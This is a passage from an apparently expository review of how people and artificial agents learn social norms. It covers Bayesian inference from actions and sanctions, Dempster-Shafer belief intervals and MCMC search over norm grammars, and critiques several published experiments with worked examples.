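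People also draw on both kinds of evidence, and *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) studies how. Tan and Ong hypothesise that people think of a norm as a constraint that everyone in a situation shares, while desires vary from person to person. A stranger's actions can then help someone infer a norm, even if those actions reveal little about what the next stranger wants.

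Suppose ten diners in a cafeteria all carry their trays to the far end of the room. If one person in five would do that without a norm, and they act independently, the chance of all ten doing it is about one in ten million. If a norm exists and each complies with probability 0.9, the chance is about 35%. The norm is therefore a far better explanation, unless the diners share a desire to do the same thing. If nine in ten people on a beach want ice cream and buy it, the chance of ten purchases in a row is also about 35%, without any norm. Other people's reactions help distinguish a norm from a shared desire, because nobody scolds a person for not buying ice cream.

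Tan and Ong recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each of them two illustrated stories. In the first, which tests an obligation, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table, although the restaurant has a place to return it. Casey has been watching without Bailey's knowledge and can either ask Bailey to return the tray or say nothing. In the second, which tests a prohibition, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street, and Darcy can either ask Avery to pick it up or keep walking.

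For each story, Tan and Ong randomly assigned participants to one of five sets of questions. In four of the sets, participants estimated the inputs to a Bayesian model, such as how likely it is that the norm exists, that Bailey wants to return the tray, and that Bailey returns it given the norm and the desire. In the fifth, about 50 people per story saw what the characters did and then judged how likely the norm and the desires were. The researchers combined the first four sets of answers using Bayes' rule and compared the results with the fifth group's judgments.

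They tried five models, which differ in how a norm is supposed to influence people. These are the correlations between each model's predictions and the participants' judgments:

| Model | Assumption | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | norms change both desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | norms change actions but not desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | norms change actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
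| Desires only | norms play no part | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | desires play no part | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Participants treated a violation as evidence that the norm did not exist. They then thought it more likely that the norm existed if an onlooker objected, and less likely if the onlooker said nothing. They also believed that a norm influences what people want and makes them more likely to comply regardless of what they want.

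Tan and Ong conclude that the fully connected model is the best account of how people think about norms. The answers about desires and actions support this directly, but the correlations are weaker evidence. In the tray story, the fully connected model did worse than both other complete models and no better than the model without norms. Its average correlation across the two stories was 0.939, only slightly higher than the joint-effect model's 0.931. Each correlation also appears to rest on only eight average judgments, and a correlation can be high even when a model's probabilities are consistently too high or too low. For example, the desire-mediation model overestimated the probability people gave to the norm against littering after seeing Avery drop the paper.

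The norms-only model fails much more clearly. A learner that attributed all behaviour to norms would make inferences very unlike people's, which is a good reason to model desires even when the aim is to learn only norms.

The experiment is less informative about how newcomers learn unfamiliar norms. Returning trays and not littering are familiar norms, and many participants were certain of them before they had seen anyone act. Seeing someone comply could therefore raise their confidence only slightly, although seeing a violation could still lower it. Tan and Ong suggest repeating the study in an alien setting where participants have no idea what the norms are. Showing participants more people would also help, because each story had only one actor and one onlooker, and the advantage of treating a norm as shared grows with the number of people observed.

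## Learning norms as belief intervals

A newcomer to a library gathers evidence of very uneven quality, such as a sign, a few remarks, a glare, and hundreds of silent readers. Some of the evidence conflicts, and there is none on many questions. Dempster-Shafer theory is a way to combine such evidence without first giving every norm a probability. Arthur Dempster laid the groundwork in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer published the full theory in 1976. Some researchers use it to learn norms from what people endorse, and others from what people say. The two approaches combine evidence by different rules, which can lead to very different conclusions about the same library.

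### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts with a question and a set of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. This set is the frame of discernment, written Θ. For the visitors' book by the library door, the question is whether signing is obligatory, optional or impermissible, so Θ has three members.

The learner divides a total mass of 1 among the subsets of Θ, giving none to the empty set. Mass on a single answer supports that answer. Mass on a pair supports the claim that one of the two is true without favouring either, and mass on the whole of Θ stands for what the learner does not know. The belief in a claim A is the mass on all the sets that imply it. Its plausibility is the mass on all the sets that are compatible with it:

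$$\mathrm{Bel}(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A} m(B)\qquad\qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\emptyset} m(B)=1-\mathrm{Bel}(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose a visitor says, "You don't have to sign," and the learner puts a mass of 0.6 on the pair {optional, impermissible}. It has slight evidence, worth 0.1, that signing is optional, and it leaves the remaining 0.3 on Θ. Each claim then has a belief interval:

| Claim | Belief | Plausibility |
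|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | 0 | 0.3 |
| Optional | 0.1 | 1 |
| Impermissible | 0 | 0.9 |
| Omissible (optional or impermissible) | 0.7 | 1 |

The learner has fairly good evidence that nobody needs to sign, but almost none about whether signing is allowed. It did not have to split the 0.6 between "optional" and "impermissible", and the visitor's remark gave it no basis for doing so.

An interval of [0, 1] means complete ignorance, while a narrow interval in the middle means the evidence is plentiful but divided. In an example from *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022), a bus driver says you may eat on the bus, two friends say you should not, a stranger says you should, and a sign says you can. The system gives each statement a mass of 0.9 and leaves 0.1 on Θ. Combining all five gives an interval of [0.47, 0.48] for both "optional" and "impermissible".

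Their system also keeps a separate frame for how common an act is, with answers from "never" to "continuously". It can therefore learn that people sometimes steal without concluding that stealing is permitted.

### One source at a time

Sarathy and colleagues published their learning algorithm in 2017. It uses evidence from sources such as readers, members of staff and signs. For each norm on a list, a source provides an endorsement (1), a rejection (0) or no information. One data instance consists of a source's values for the whole list and a weight, which reflects both the source's reliability and how reliably the learner recognised the context.

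The frame of discernment contains every possible string of ones and zeros for the list. All the mass starts on the whole frame, so every norm begins with the interval [0, 1]. For each data instance d and each norm N, the algorithm takes three steps:

1. Choose a weight p₁ for what it has learned so far and a weight p₂ for the new instance, with p₁ + p₂ = 1.
2. Work out the belief and plausibility of the norm given the instance.
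3. Average the old and new values:

$$\mathrm{Bel}(N)_{new}=p_1\,\mathrm{Bel}(N)_{old}+p_2\,\mathrm{Bel}(N\mid d)$$
$$\mathrm{Pl}(N)_{new}=p_1\,\mathrm{Pl}(N)_{old}+p_2\,\mathrm{Pl}(N\mid d)$$

Step 2 uses a formula from Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern:

$$\mathrm{Bel}(N\mid d)=\frac{\mathrm{Bel}(N\cap d)}{\mathrm{Bel}(N\cap d)+\mathrm{Pl}(d\setminus N)}$$

Here N ∩ d is the part of the instance in which the norm holds, and d ∖ N is the part in which it does not. The learner has to calculate these from the new instance's own mass, because using its initial beliefs would mean dividing zero by zero. If the source has answered every question, the result is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. Each answer therefore moves both ends of the interval a fraction p₂ of the way towards 1 or 0.

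The source's reliability cancels out of that ratio, so a designer who trusts a librarian more than a tourist has to give the librarian a larger p₂. The answers about other norms also cancel out, so when the answers are complete, the update doesn't use the connections between norms that the strings can represent.

Suppose p₂ is 0.02 throughout. Fifty answers then produce these intervals:

| Fifty answers to "Is talking permitted here?" | Interval |
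|---|---|
| All yes | [0.64, 1] |
| Yes and no in turn | [0.31, 0.68] |
| 25 yes, then 25 no | [0.24, 0.60] |
| 25 no, then 25 yes | [0.40, 0.76] |

Each interval has a width of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. The width depends only on how many answers the learner has and how much weight it gave them, while the position depends on what the answers were, so the algorithm can distinguish ignorance from disagreement.

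The last two rows contain the same answers in a different order. The fiftieth answer counts 2.7 times as much as the first, because each new answer reduces the weight of the earlier ones. Sarathy and colleagues present such order effects as a feature that a designer can tune.

A similar effect seems to appear in data. Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020), in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, used the algorithm to learn how people interpret polite requests. They asked students what a speaker might mean by asking a waiter, "Can you get some noodles?" Two of the interpretations each received 27% support, but the algorithm gave one an interval of [0.194, 0.461] and the other [0.024, 0.291]. The intervals are equally wide but have different centres, most likely because of the order of the answers. This matters because Wen and colleagues accept or reject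 a norm by the centre of its interval, which is 0.33 for the first interpretation and 0.16 for the second.

Missing answers cause another problem. When a source gives no information about a norm, step 2 yields [0, 1], so the update widens the interval. A visitor who revealed nothing about talking would leave the learner less sure about talking than before. Skipping such a visitor for that norm would be better.

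### The library and the boardroom

Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on the yes-or-no answers from the second photograph experiment, treating each participant as one source and weighting all sources equally. Two simulated agents went through answers about a library and then about a boardroom, as if walking from one room into the other. One agent always knew which room it was in. The other was unsure near the doorway and counted what it observed there towards both rooms.

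| Permission | People who said yes | Agent sure of its context | Agent unsure of its context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Using computers in the boardroom | no data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |

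The agent that was sure of its context distinguished the norms of the two rooms, and its intervals contained the survey figure for all ten permissions with data. Nobody had been asked about computers in the boardroom, so the agent correctly remained completely ignorant about them.

The unsure agent's intervals are narrower, about 0.22 wide instead of 0.37, but less accurate. Six of the ten miss the survey figure, three of them by 0.09 or more. The interval for talking in the library is entirely above one half, although most people said that talking was not permitted there. Everyone had accepted talking in the boardroom, and some of those answers affected the agent's beliefs about the library.

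The researchers had predicted that an agent unsure of its context would be less certain of its norms, but also that counting observations twice would narrow its intervals. Only the narrowing appears for the permissions in the table that have data. This added certainty is unjustified, since both agents saw the same people. If each answer had a fixed weight, intervals of 0.22 instead of 0.37 would imply about 50% more evidence for every norm. An agent that divided each doubtful observation between the two rooms would avoid this error, though its estimates would still be somewhat off.

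The width of an interval therefore shows how much evidence the learner thinks it has, not whether that evidence belongs to the right context. Comparing two agents' intervals might not expose the error either. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that agents could count as agreeing if their intervals overlap or if the centres are close. The intervals for talking in the library overlap slightly, so the agents would agree by the first test, even though the centres are 0.46 and 0.68. The published results also come from single runs, so they do not show how much the intervals would vary if the answers came in another order.

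A larger gap between this test and learning by observation is that every participant had answered a direct question about what is permitted, while a robot watching a library gets no such answers. Sarathy and colleagues propose to treat a person who is quiet in the library as endorsing the norm that one must be quiet there. That is a strong assumption, because people are often quiet for reasons other than a norm, and their silence is also consistent with a mere permission to be quiet. Someone who talks under a "No talking" sign would count as endorsing a permission to talk. The algorithm would also give a solitary reader's silence as much weight as the silence of a group of friends, unless the designer set p₂ separately for each case using something like the likelihood ratios described earlier.

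### A robot that asks

A robot can avoid that assumption by asking, as the humanoid robot Pepper did in *What am I allowed to do here?* (Ayub and Wagner, 2020). An experimenter drove Pepper to ten locations on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each location, Pepper filmed the scene and guessed what kind of place it was. It got four of the five unfamiliar kinds right and four of the five familiar ones. The experimenter then typed in the correct label, so Pepper's mistakes about the context did not affect the norms it learned.

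Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to do something there, such as talk loudly, be quiet or walk. The experimenter typed answers based on earlier studies of norms. A single answer set the interval to [1, 1] for yes or [0, 0] for no. When the first library forbade quiet talking and the second allowed it, the interval went from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5].

Here the intervals no longer measure ignorance. A single answer makes the robot completely certain, and a second, contradictory answer widens the interval. The 2017 update with equal weights would instead have moved [0, 0] to [0.5, 0.5]. Pepper ended up with intervals for 24 permissions, 18 of them fully certain and 6 not. Since it could ask only 30 questions, it must have asked once about each certain permission and twice about each of the other six. So every time Pepper repeated a question in a second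 place of the same kind, it got the opposite answer, which is a good reason to distrust the 18 intervals based on one answer.

Ayub and Wagner showed that a robot can collect this kind of evidence quickly, with about ten seconds of questions per location. They limited the questions to three to avoid annoying the person answering. They also assumed that the answers were correct, which a robot asking strangers could not do.

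### Weighing what people say

People do not always say what they believe. In his dissertation, Olson gives the example of a meat-eater who tells a group of vegans that eating animals is wrong. Olson treats a statement as evidence about the speaker's norm, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the speaker is to be sincere.

The hearer estimates the chance that a speaker is telling the truth by asking how often it would itself do so in the same situation. An ordinary person can start from experiences such as embarrassment or fear of losing a job. Olson acknowledges that an artificial agent without such experience cannot yet estimate reliability in this way.

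He then sets out five requirements for any rule that combines statements about a norm:

- Statements that agree strengthen each other, and statements that disagree weaken each other.
- The order of the statements makes no difference.
- How the learner groups them makes no difference.
- Counting the same statement twice has no effect.
- No speaker's statement completely cancels another's.

Dempster's rule of combination meets the first three. To combine two mass functions, the learner multiplies each mass in one by each mass in the other and assigns the product to whatever the two sets have in common. If they have nothing in common, the product counts as conflict, K. The learner discards the conflict and scales up the rest so that it sums to 1:

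$$m_{12}(C)=\frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{A\cap B=C} m_1(A)\,m_2(B)\qquad\qquad K=\sum_{A\cap B=\emptyset} m_1(A)\,m_2(B)$$

In Olson's example, you visit an unfamiliar society. A friend who lives there tells you in a quiet library that you don't have to wear shoes in public. You give her a reliability of 0.9. Later a barista, whose boss has just scolded him, shouts at a customer to put on shoes, and you give him a reliability of 0.3. The friend's statement supports the view that wearing shoes in public is omissible, and the barista's supports the view that it is obligatory.

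| | Friend: omissible, 0.9 | Friend: uncommitted, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Barista: obligatory, 0.3** | conflict, 0.27 | obligatory, 0.03 |
| **Barista: uncommitted, 0.7** | omissible, 0.63 | uncommitted, 0.07 |

Dividing by 1 − 0.27 gives a mass of about 0.86 for "omissible", 0.04 for "obligatory" and 0.10 for no conclusion. The interval for "omissible" is therefore [0.86, 0.96]. Nobody has said anything to distinguish "optional" from "impermissible", so each has the interval [0, 0.96], and you can be fairly confident that taking your shoes off is allowed without knowing whether it is required.

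A drawback of discarding conflict is that the final intervals don't show how much mass the rule discarded. In the bus example, the five statements contradict one another so much that the rule discards 99.8% of the mass before scaling up the remainder, yet the final intervals are only 0.005 wide.

### Doubt, repetition and consistency

Dempster's rule breaks the last two requirements. If you gave the friend a reliability of 1, the barista's statement would have no effect. And if you combined her statement with itself, your confidence in it would rise from 0.9 to 0.99.

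In one of Olson's two repairs to the rule, the learner moves a small share of the mass to Θ when a speaker's statement leaves none there. This also helps with a problem Lotfi Zadeh pointed out. Suppose one witness is 99% sure that shoes are obligatory, another is 99% sure that they are impermissible, and both give the remaining 1% to "optional". Under Dempster's rule, shoes are then certainly optional, because that is the only answer neither witness excludes. If the learner first moves 0.1 of each witness's mass to Θ, "optional" gets about 1% and the other two answers get 47% each.

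However, the correction applies only to speakers with a reliability of exactly 1. With a doubt of 0.1, the learner treats a reliability of 1 as 0.9 but leaves a reliability of 0.99 unchanged, so a speaker it trusts completely carries less weight than one it trusts slightly less. Capping every speaker's reliability would fix this.

To prevent double counting, the learner records which statements each mass function includes. It combines two mass functions only if they share no statements. If one includes all the statements of the other, the learner keeps the one with more statements. If they overlap only partly, the result is undefined. For example, two robots that had each talked to 20 people, five of them the same, could not merge their conclusions, but they could start again from the 35 original statements if they had kept them.

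The learner needs a definite answer to act on a norm or predict what people will do. Olson counts a claim as believed if the average of its belief and plausibility is at least 0.9, a threshold he describes as arbitrary. In the shoes example, the average is 0.91, so the learner concludes that wearing shoes in public is omissible.

He also proves that the learner can never believe two incompatible claims, such as "obligatory" and "impermissible", about the same behaviour in the same context. The proof works for any threshold above one half:

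1. Suppose the learner believes two incompatible claims, D and E.
2. The average for D is above one half, and Pl(D) = 1 − Bel(not D), so Bel(D) > Bel(not D).
3. E implies "not D", so all the mass that supports E also supports "not D". Therefore Bel(not D) ≥ Bel(E), and so Bel(D) > Bel(E).
4. The same argument with D and E exchanged gives Bel(E) > Bel(D), which is a contradiction.

The learner can also infer that whatever is obligatory is permissible. But Olson deliberately leaves out inheritance, the principle behind many of the paradoxes of standard deontic logic. A theory of what people believe has to allow for a population that believes harming people is wrong and knows that war harms people, but doesn't believe that war is wrong.

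If nobody has contradicted a claim, its plausibility is 1, so a single statement passes the threshold once its reliability reaches 0.8. A learner could therefore draw a conclusion about an entire society after meeting one person. Olson acknowledges that a learner using his theory may attribute the norms of people who have spoken to those who have not, and calls this a potential for prejudice. A stricter learner could apply the threshold to belief alone, an option that Wen and colleagues mention for their own norms.

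This also limits what the tests show. Olson and Forbus's earlier system found the norm in all 100 simple sentences that stated one, and wrongly found one in 4 of 135 others. For his dissertation, Olson trained a learner on 133 statements, each with a reliability of 0.9, about 109 combinations of behaviour and context. The learner answered all 109 questions about these combinations correctly. But at least 85 of them had only one statement, which is enough to pass the threshold without combining evidence. When Olson reversed every norm in the data, the learner accepted the reversed norms, including a duty to hit people. A theory of what a population believes should accept such norms, but whether an agent should act on them is a separate question.

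### Ten speakers against one

Suppose that after the friend and the barista, nine more people tell you to put on your shoes, each with a reliability of 0.3. If the ten are independent, the chance that none of them is reliable is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so their combined support for "obligatory" is 0.97. Combining this with the friend's 0.9 for "omissible" by Dempster's rule gives "obligatory" an interval of [0.77, 0.80] and "omissible" one of [0.20, 0.23]. Seven such speakers are enough to give "obligatory" more support than "omissible", and thirteen take "obligatory" past the threshold.

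This is reasonable if the ten speakers are unconnected. But you gave the barista only 0.3 because his boss was watching. If all ten work in the same café for the same boss, they are probably all sincere or all insincere together. Their statements then provide little more evidence than one, and "omissible" should stay near 0.86. The rule cannot account for this because it requires the mass functions to be independent and has no way to represent a shared cause.

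The protection against repetition does not help here either, since the ten statements are different events. Ten repetitions of the same demand by one person would also count separately. Olson suggests counting only each person's latest statement, which would solve the problem of one person repeating a demand but not the problem in the café example. A learner could also combine all the statements made under the same pressure into one before applying the rule, as the earlier example did with groups of friends.

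The 2017 algorithm has a cruder version of the problem, because it doesn't check whether two instances come from the same source. A robot that recorded the same silent reader once a minute would have 60 endorsements of silence after an hour.

### When a population is divided

Dempster's rule and the 2017 algorithm's averaging differ most when people disagree. If 100 people answer as the survey participants did, 42 say that talking in the library is permitted and 58 say that it is not. Averaging produces an interval around 0.42, which correctly shows a divided population. If the learner instead treats each answer as a statement with a reliability of 0.9 and combines them with Dempster's rule, 42 answers on each side cancel out, and each of the remaining 16 multiplies the odds that talking is forbidden by ten. The learner concludes that the library forbids talking, at odds of 10¹⁶ to 1. Even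 with a reliability of 0.3, the odds are about 300 to 1.

Averaging estimates the share of people who endorse a norm, whereas Dempster's rule treats each speaker's report as evidence about a single fact, the population's norm. Olson explicitly assumes that a belief of one member is a belief of the group. This cannot hold for both members when two sincerely disagree, so the near-certainty for a divided population is an artefact of the assumption.

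The witness model does fit some norms. A library either has a written rule about food or it doesn't, and ten staff members who say it does are ten witnesses to the same rule. For unwritten norms that exist only because people hold them, the share is usually more useful to know. A share of 42% may also suggest that "talking" is too broad a category, whereas odds of 10¹⁶ to 1 would give the learner no reason to look for a narrower one.

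### Whether order should matter

Olson argues that once the learner has judged how reliable each statement is, the order in which it heard them should not matter. You should reach the same conclusion about shoes whether you meet the friend or the barista first. This is hard to dispute for a norm that stays the same, and the two intervals for 27% support in the noodle study look like a defect.

A fixed p₂ makes more sense when norms change. Suppose a library that forbids talking begins to allow it after the learner has heard 50 people say no. With p₂ at 0.02, the centre of the interval for "talking is permitted" passes one half after 25 people have said yes. With Dempster's rule, this takes 51 people if all the speakers are equally reliable, and more if the old norm lasted longer.

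But the order in which a learner hears statements is only a rough guide to when they were true. A robot might read an old notice after talking to a member of staff, and averaging would then favour the notice. It seems better to give older statements less weight and then combine all the statements with a rule that ignores order. That would satisfy Olson's requirement, since age would be part of judging how reliable a statement is.

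### Whether a learner can do without priors

The main argument for belief intervals over Bayes' rule is that the learner does not need a prior, which is a probability assigned to each norm before seeing any evidence. Sarathy and colleagues consider this useful when priors are hard to justify. Olson argues that nobody could obtain them at all, since we cannot observe people's beliefs as we observe rolls of a die. Giving each of the three statuses a prior of one third would assume knowledge that the learner does not have.

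The ambiguity of "you don't have to" is a weaker reason to abandon Bayes' rule than it may appear, because a Bayesian learner can treat the remark as equally probable whether shoes are optional or impermissible. The remark then leaves the ratio between those two probabilities unchanged. In the shoes example, suppose the friend's remark is ten times as probable if shoes are omissible as if they are obligatory, and the barista's is 0.7 times as probable. With a prior of one third for each status, Bayes' rule gives "omissible" a probability of 0.93, which is within the interval [0.86, 0.96].

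However, other priors can give values outside the interval. A traveller who starts 90% sure that shoes are obligatory, because they are in most places she knows, would reach only 0.44. She could include her experience as another statement in Dempster's rule, but she would have to choose a number for it, just as she would for a prior. Learners often have relevant knowledge of this kind, from other libraries or from surveys, and ignoring it is not neutral.

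The number that replaces the prior is no easier to observe. Someone who can estimate how often a frightened barista would tell the truth is already estimating a probability about hidden beliefs. Averaging has its own hidden choice in p₂, which determines how quickly the learner becomes sure. Suppose 21 of 50 people say that talking is permitted. These are the ranges that three methods would give:

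| Method | Range |
|---|---|
| Averaging with p₂ fixed at 0.02, answers evenly mixed | 0.27 to 0.63 |
| Averaging with every answer counted equally | 0.41 to 0.43 |
| Bayesian estimate of the share, uniform prior, 95% range | 0.29 to 0.56 |

The learner counts every answer equally if it sets p₂ to 1/2 for the first answer, 1/3 for the second, 1/4 for the third and so on. After n answers, y of them yes, the interval runs from y/(n + 1) to (y + 1)/(n + 1). These endpoints are the estimates of two Bayesians whose priors each count as one extra answer, a no for the lower end and a yes for the upper. The interval is therefore the range of estimates from a set of priors, and a learner unsure of its prior could reach it by applying Bayes' rule to each prior in the set.

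Only the Bayesian range in the table accounts for chance in which 50 people answered. A Bayesian learner that keeps a distribution over the share, instead of a single probability, can therefore also distinguish ignorance from disagreement. The remaining advantages of belief intervals are practical. They are simple to compute, and they let a learner record an ambiguous remark without deciding what else the speaker might have said.

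## Bayesian learning from actions and sanctions

The library examples so far assumed how probable an observation is with and without a norm. Cranefield and colleagues calculate these probabilities from a model of how people choose what to do. Their learner uses both the plans people avoid and the sanctions they receive.

### The odds of each norm

The learner watches people move through a graph of states. It knows where each person started, where they are going and every route they could have taken. An observation is a path, with a mark at each step where somebody reacted as if to a violation. For each candidate norm, the learner tracks the odds that the norm exists against the hypothesis that there are no norms. Each observation multiplies those odds by one likelihood ratio for the path and another for the reactions.

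For the path, the model assumes that a person respects the norm with probability c and ignores it otherwise. Someone who respects it picks at random from the routes that comply, and someone who ignores it picks at random from all the routes. If a is the share of routes that comply, the ratios are:

$$\text{complying path: } 1-c+\frac{c}{a}\qquad\qquad \text{violating path: } 1-c$$

When every available route complies, a is 1 and so is the ratio. The learner therefore gets no evidence for a ban on walking through walls, because no route goes through a wall. When few routes comply, taking one is strong evidence for the norm. When none comply, making the trip counts as a violation because, under the model, anyone who respected the norm would have given up the trip.

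The reactions are noisy because people miss some violations, let others pass, and sometimes punish an act that breaks no norm. Suppose a violation draws a reaction with probability q and any other step draws one with probability u. If a step would violate the norm being tested, a reaction to it multiplies the odds that the norm is in force by q/u, and the absence of a reaction multiplies them by (1 − q)/(1 − u). Reactions at other steps leave the odds unchanged.

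### A room that may be off limits

Take the norm "never enter this room". One route in four avoids the room, 10% of people ignore norms, and people sanction 80% of violations and 1% of innocent entries. What a visitor does then changes the odds as follows:

| The visitor | Ratio for the path | Ratio for the reaction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoids the room | 0.1 + 0.9/0.25 = 3.7 | 1 | 3.7 |
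| enters and draws a sanction | 0.1 | 0.8/0.01 = 80 | 8 |
| enters and draws none | 0.1 | 0.2/0.99 ≈ 0.2 | about 0.02 |

A learner that starts with odds of 1 to 100 might see this:

| Observation | Odds that the norm exists | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| four visitors avoid the room | 1.9 to 1 | 65% |
| one enters and draws a sanction | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| one enters and draws none | 1 to 3.3 | 23% |
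| three more avoid the room | 15 to 1 | 94% |

An entry that draws a sanction is better evidence for the norm than an act of compliance. A learner that could not see reactions would multiply the odds of the norm by 0.1 for any entry, sanctioned or not. The model gives every violation the same chance of being noticed, so it also multiplies the odds by 0.02 for an entry at midnight with nobody there to object, when the correct factor is 0.1.

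### Almost 2,000 candidate norms

In a short 2015 summary, Cranefield and colleagues reported results for a graph with almost 2,000 possible norms. Their learner watched others, then acted on the ten norms with the highest odds, and achieved an F1 score of up to 0.95. This score combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, and is low if either is low. Precision here is the share of the learner's own plans that comply with the true norms, so a learner with low precision breaks norms. Recall is the share of truly compliant plans that the learner still allows itself, so a learner with low recall rules out plans it was free to follow.

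The full paper of 2016 gives a less flattering picture. The graph had seven true norms, and the learner kept the 18 highest-ranked candidates. After 20 observed journeys, averaged over 50 runs, it compared with the two older methods like this (precision, then recall):

| People who ignore the norms | Bayesian method | Sanctions only | Avoided plans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65%, 96% | 45%, 5% | 0%, 0% |
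| 30% | 67%, 85% | 5%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| 60% | 62%, 81% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 100% | 57%, 74% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The Bayesian method is clearly the best of the three, and its results barely worsen when many people ignore the norms. But a precision of 65% means that about a third of the learner's own journeys would break a norm, and the first row gives an F1 score of only about 0.77. In the earlier summary, compliant behaviour was 70% or more with many norms in force and up to 99% with few.

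Cranefield and colleagues attribute the zeros to the older methods inferring too many norms and so ruling out every compliant plan. That fits the method based on avoided plans, which kept 25 or more norms. But the method based on sanctions kept only about 8 in the first row, fewer than the Bayesian learner, so its zeros must come from which norms it kept. Cranefield and colleagues also concede that the older methods could not express all the norms in the test.

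The benefit of seeing sanctions is less clear. The 2015 summary reports a significantly better F1 score when the learner can see them. In the 2016 experiment where 30% of people ignored the norms, seeing sanctions raised precision but lowered recall, perhaps because the learner mistook some personal punishments for sanctions. The paper nevertheless concludes that sanctions substantially improve recall. The gain in precision makes sense, because seeing people punished for an act gives the learner a good reason not to try it. The conditions also favoured learning from sanctions, since observers noticed and sanctioned 98% of all violations.

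The learner adopts a fixed number of the top-ranked norms, even if some have worse odds than no norm at all. Only the ranking counts, so the starting odds don't matter. But in a place with no norms, the learner will still adopt ten or eighteen.

### A year of diplomatic news

Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, applied the method to real-world data instead of simulations. GDELT is a public database of events that software extracts from news reports. They used a year of dealings between governments, from June 2018 to June 2019, and sorted the events into 20 types such as "consult", "threaten" and "provide aid". They then linked events that appeared in the same reports, which produced 513,906 sequences, each about one pair of countries.

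Nobody has a list of the plans open to a government, so Murali and colleagues represented behaviour without norms using a statistical model that predicts the next event from the ones before it. They fitted this model to all the sequences. They counted disapproving, rejecting and reducing relations as sanctions, but left out threats and fighting because they thought norms probably govern those acts. Their 1,640 candidate norms were obligations and prohibitions, each on one type of event and some conditional on an earlier event.

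Of these, 173 came out as more probable than no norm, and 154 of the 173 were conditional obligations. Three of the top six were:

| Norm | How often countries comply | How often a violation draws a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| consult the other country | 22.5% | 1.1% |
| if the other country consults you, consult it | 49.7% | 1.9% |
| if you consult a country, later express an intent to cooperate with it | 2.0% | 0.9% |

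The last of these is hard to accept as a norm. Countries almost never follow it and almost never object when others don't, so it fails both parts of Malle and colleagues' definition. Murali and colleagues did show that adding the top norm to their statistical model explained the data better (p < 0.0173). The sequences therefore contain a pattern the original model missed, but that pattern could have many causes, such as the tendency of meetings to lead to more meetings.

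The top norm's log odds of 75,355 amount to an average likelihood ratio of only about 1.16 per sequence (assuming natural logarithms). The total is so large because the method treats half a million sequences as independent. They were not independent, because the researchers copied any event with more than 250 mentions, making one copy per mention, to stop famous events from linking unrelated stories. A single summit could therefore count hundreds of times. The model of behaviour without norms was also based on the same countries whose norms the learner was looking for, so any norm they do follow is already part of the baseline.

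### Searching a grammar of norms

Both of these learners score every candidate on a finite list. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar that can generate infinitely many norms. The grammar also supplies the prior, which gives a probability of one half to there being no norm and higher probability to shorter and more general norms.

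Since the learner can't score every norm, it searches with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which wanders among the possibilities and spends more time on the probable ones:

1. Generate a norm at random from the grammar.
2. Pick a random part of it and replace that part with a newly generated one.
3. Compare the two versions by prior and by how well they explain the observations, with a correction for how easily the search moves from one to the other.
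4. Move to the new version if it does at least as well. If it does worse, move with a probability that depends on how much worse.
5. Repeat from step 2.

If the search runs long enough, the share of time it spends on each norm approaches that norm's posterior probability. Cranefield and Dhiman added a penalty for norms that explain the observations no better than having no norm, which stops the search from spending time on norms about things nobody is doing.

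They tested it on a simulated robot arm that clears five coloured blocks into three zones. The true norm was that after a red block goes into zone 1, the next block must go into zone 2, except that square blocks may go into zone 3. The learner can discover this permission because it is an exception to an obligation. Without it, putting a square block in zone 3 at that point would be a violation. A permission that overrides nothing would not affect behaviour, so the learner's preference for short norms would remove it.

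When at most a quarter of the task runs ignored the norm, the learner gave the highest probability to the true norm or an equivalent one. When more runs ignored it, "no norm" sometimes received a higher probability. Even so, an agent that followed the search's most-visited norm complied with the true norm in at least 77% of its runs at every level of disobedience tested. The norm restricts only the moves after a red block goes into zone 1, so an agent that knew nothing would often have complied by chance, which makes the 77% figure less impressive.

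On the older task with 1,932 norms, the search did about as well as scoring the whole list when 1% of people ignored the norms (precision 68%, recall 90%), and somewhat worse when 30% did. The search is a good way to find a promising norm, but its probabilities are not yet a reliable guide to how sure to be of it. A standard check compares several independent searches and yields a number that should fall towards 1 as they settle on the same distribution, but in these experiments it rose from 1.05 to 1.24.

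### Agents that assume shared norms

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan start from rewards instead of a list of routes. They use a Markov game, in which several agents with their own rewards act at once, and their joint actions determine the next state. In a norm-augmented Markov game, each agent also has beliefs about which set of norms everyone complies with, and assigns a penalty to breaking the norms it believes in.

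Like the people in Tan and Ong's theory, the learner assumes that one set of norms binds the whole group while desires differ, so it can pool the evidence from every agent. If N is a set of norms, h the history so far and a the actions the learner has just seen, its beliefs change by Bayes' rule:

$$P(N\mid h,a)\;\propto\; P(a\mid h,N)\,P(N\mid h)$$

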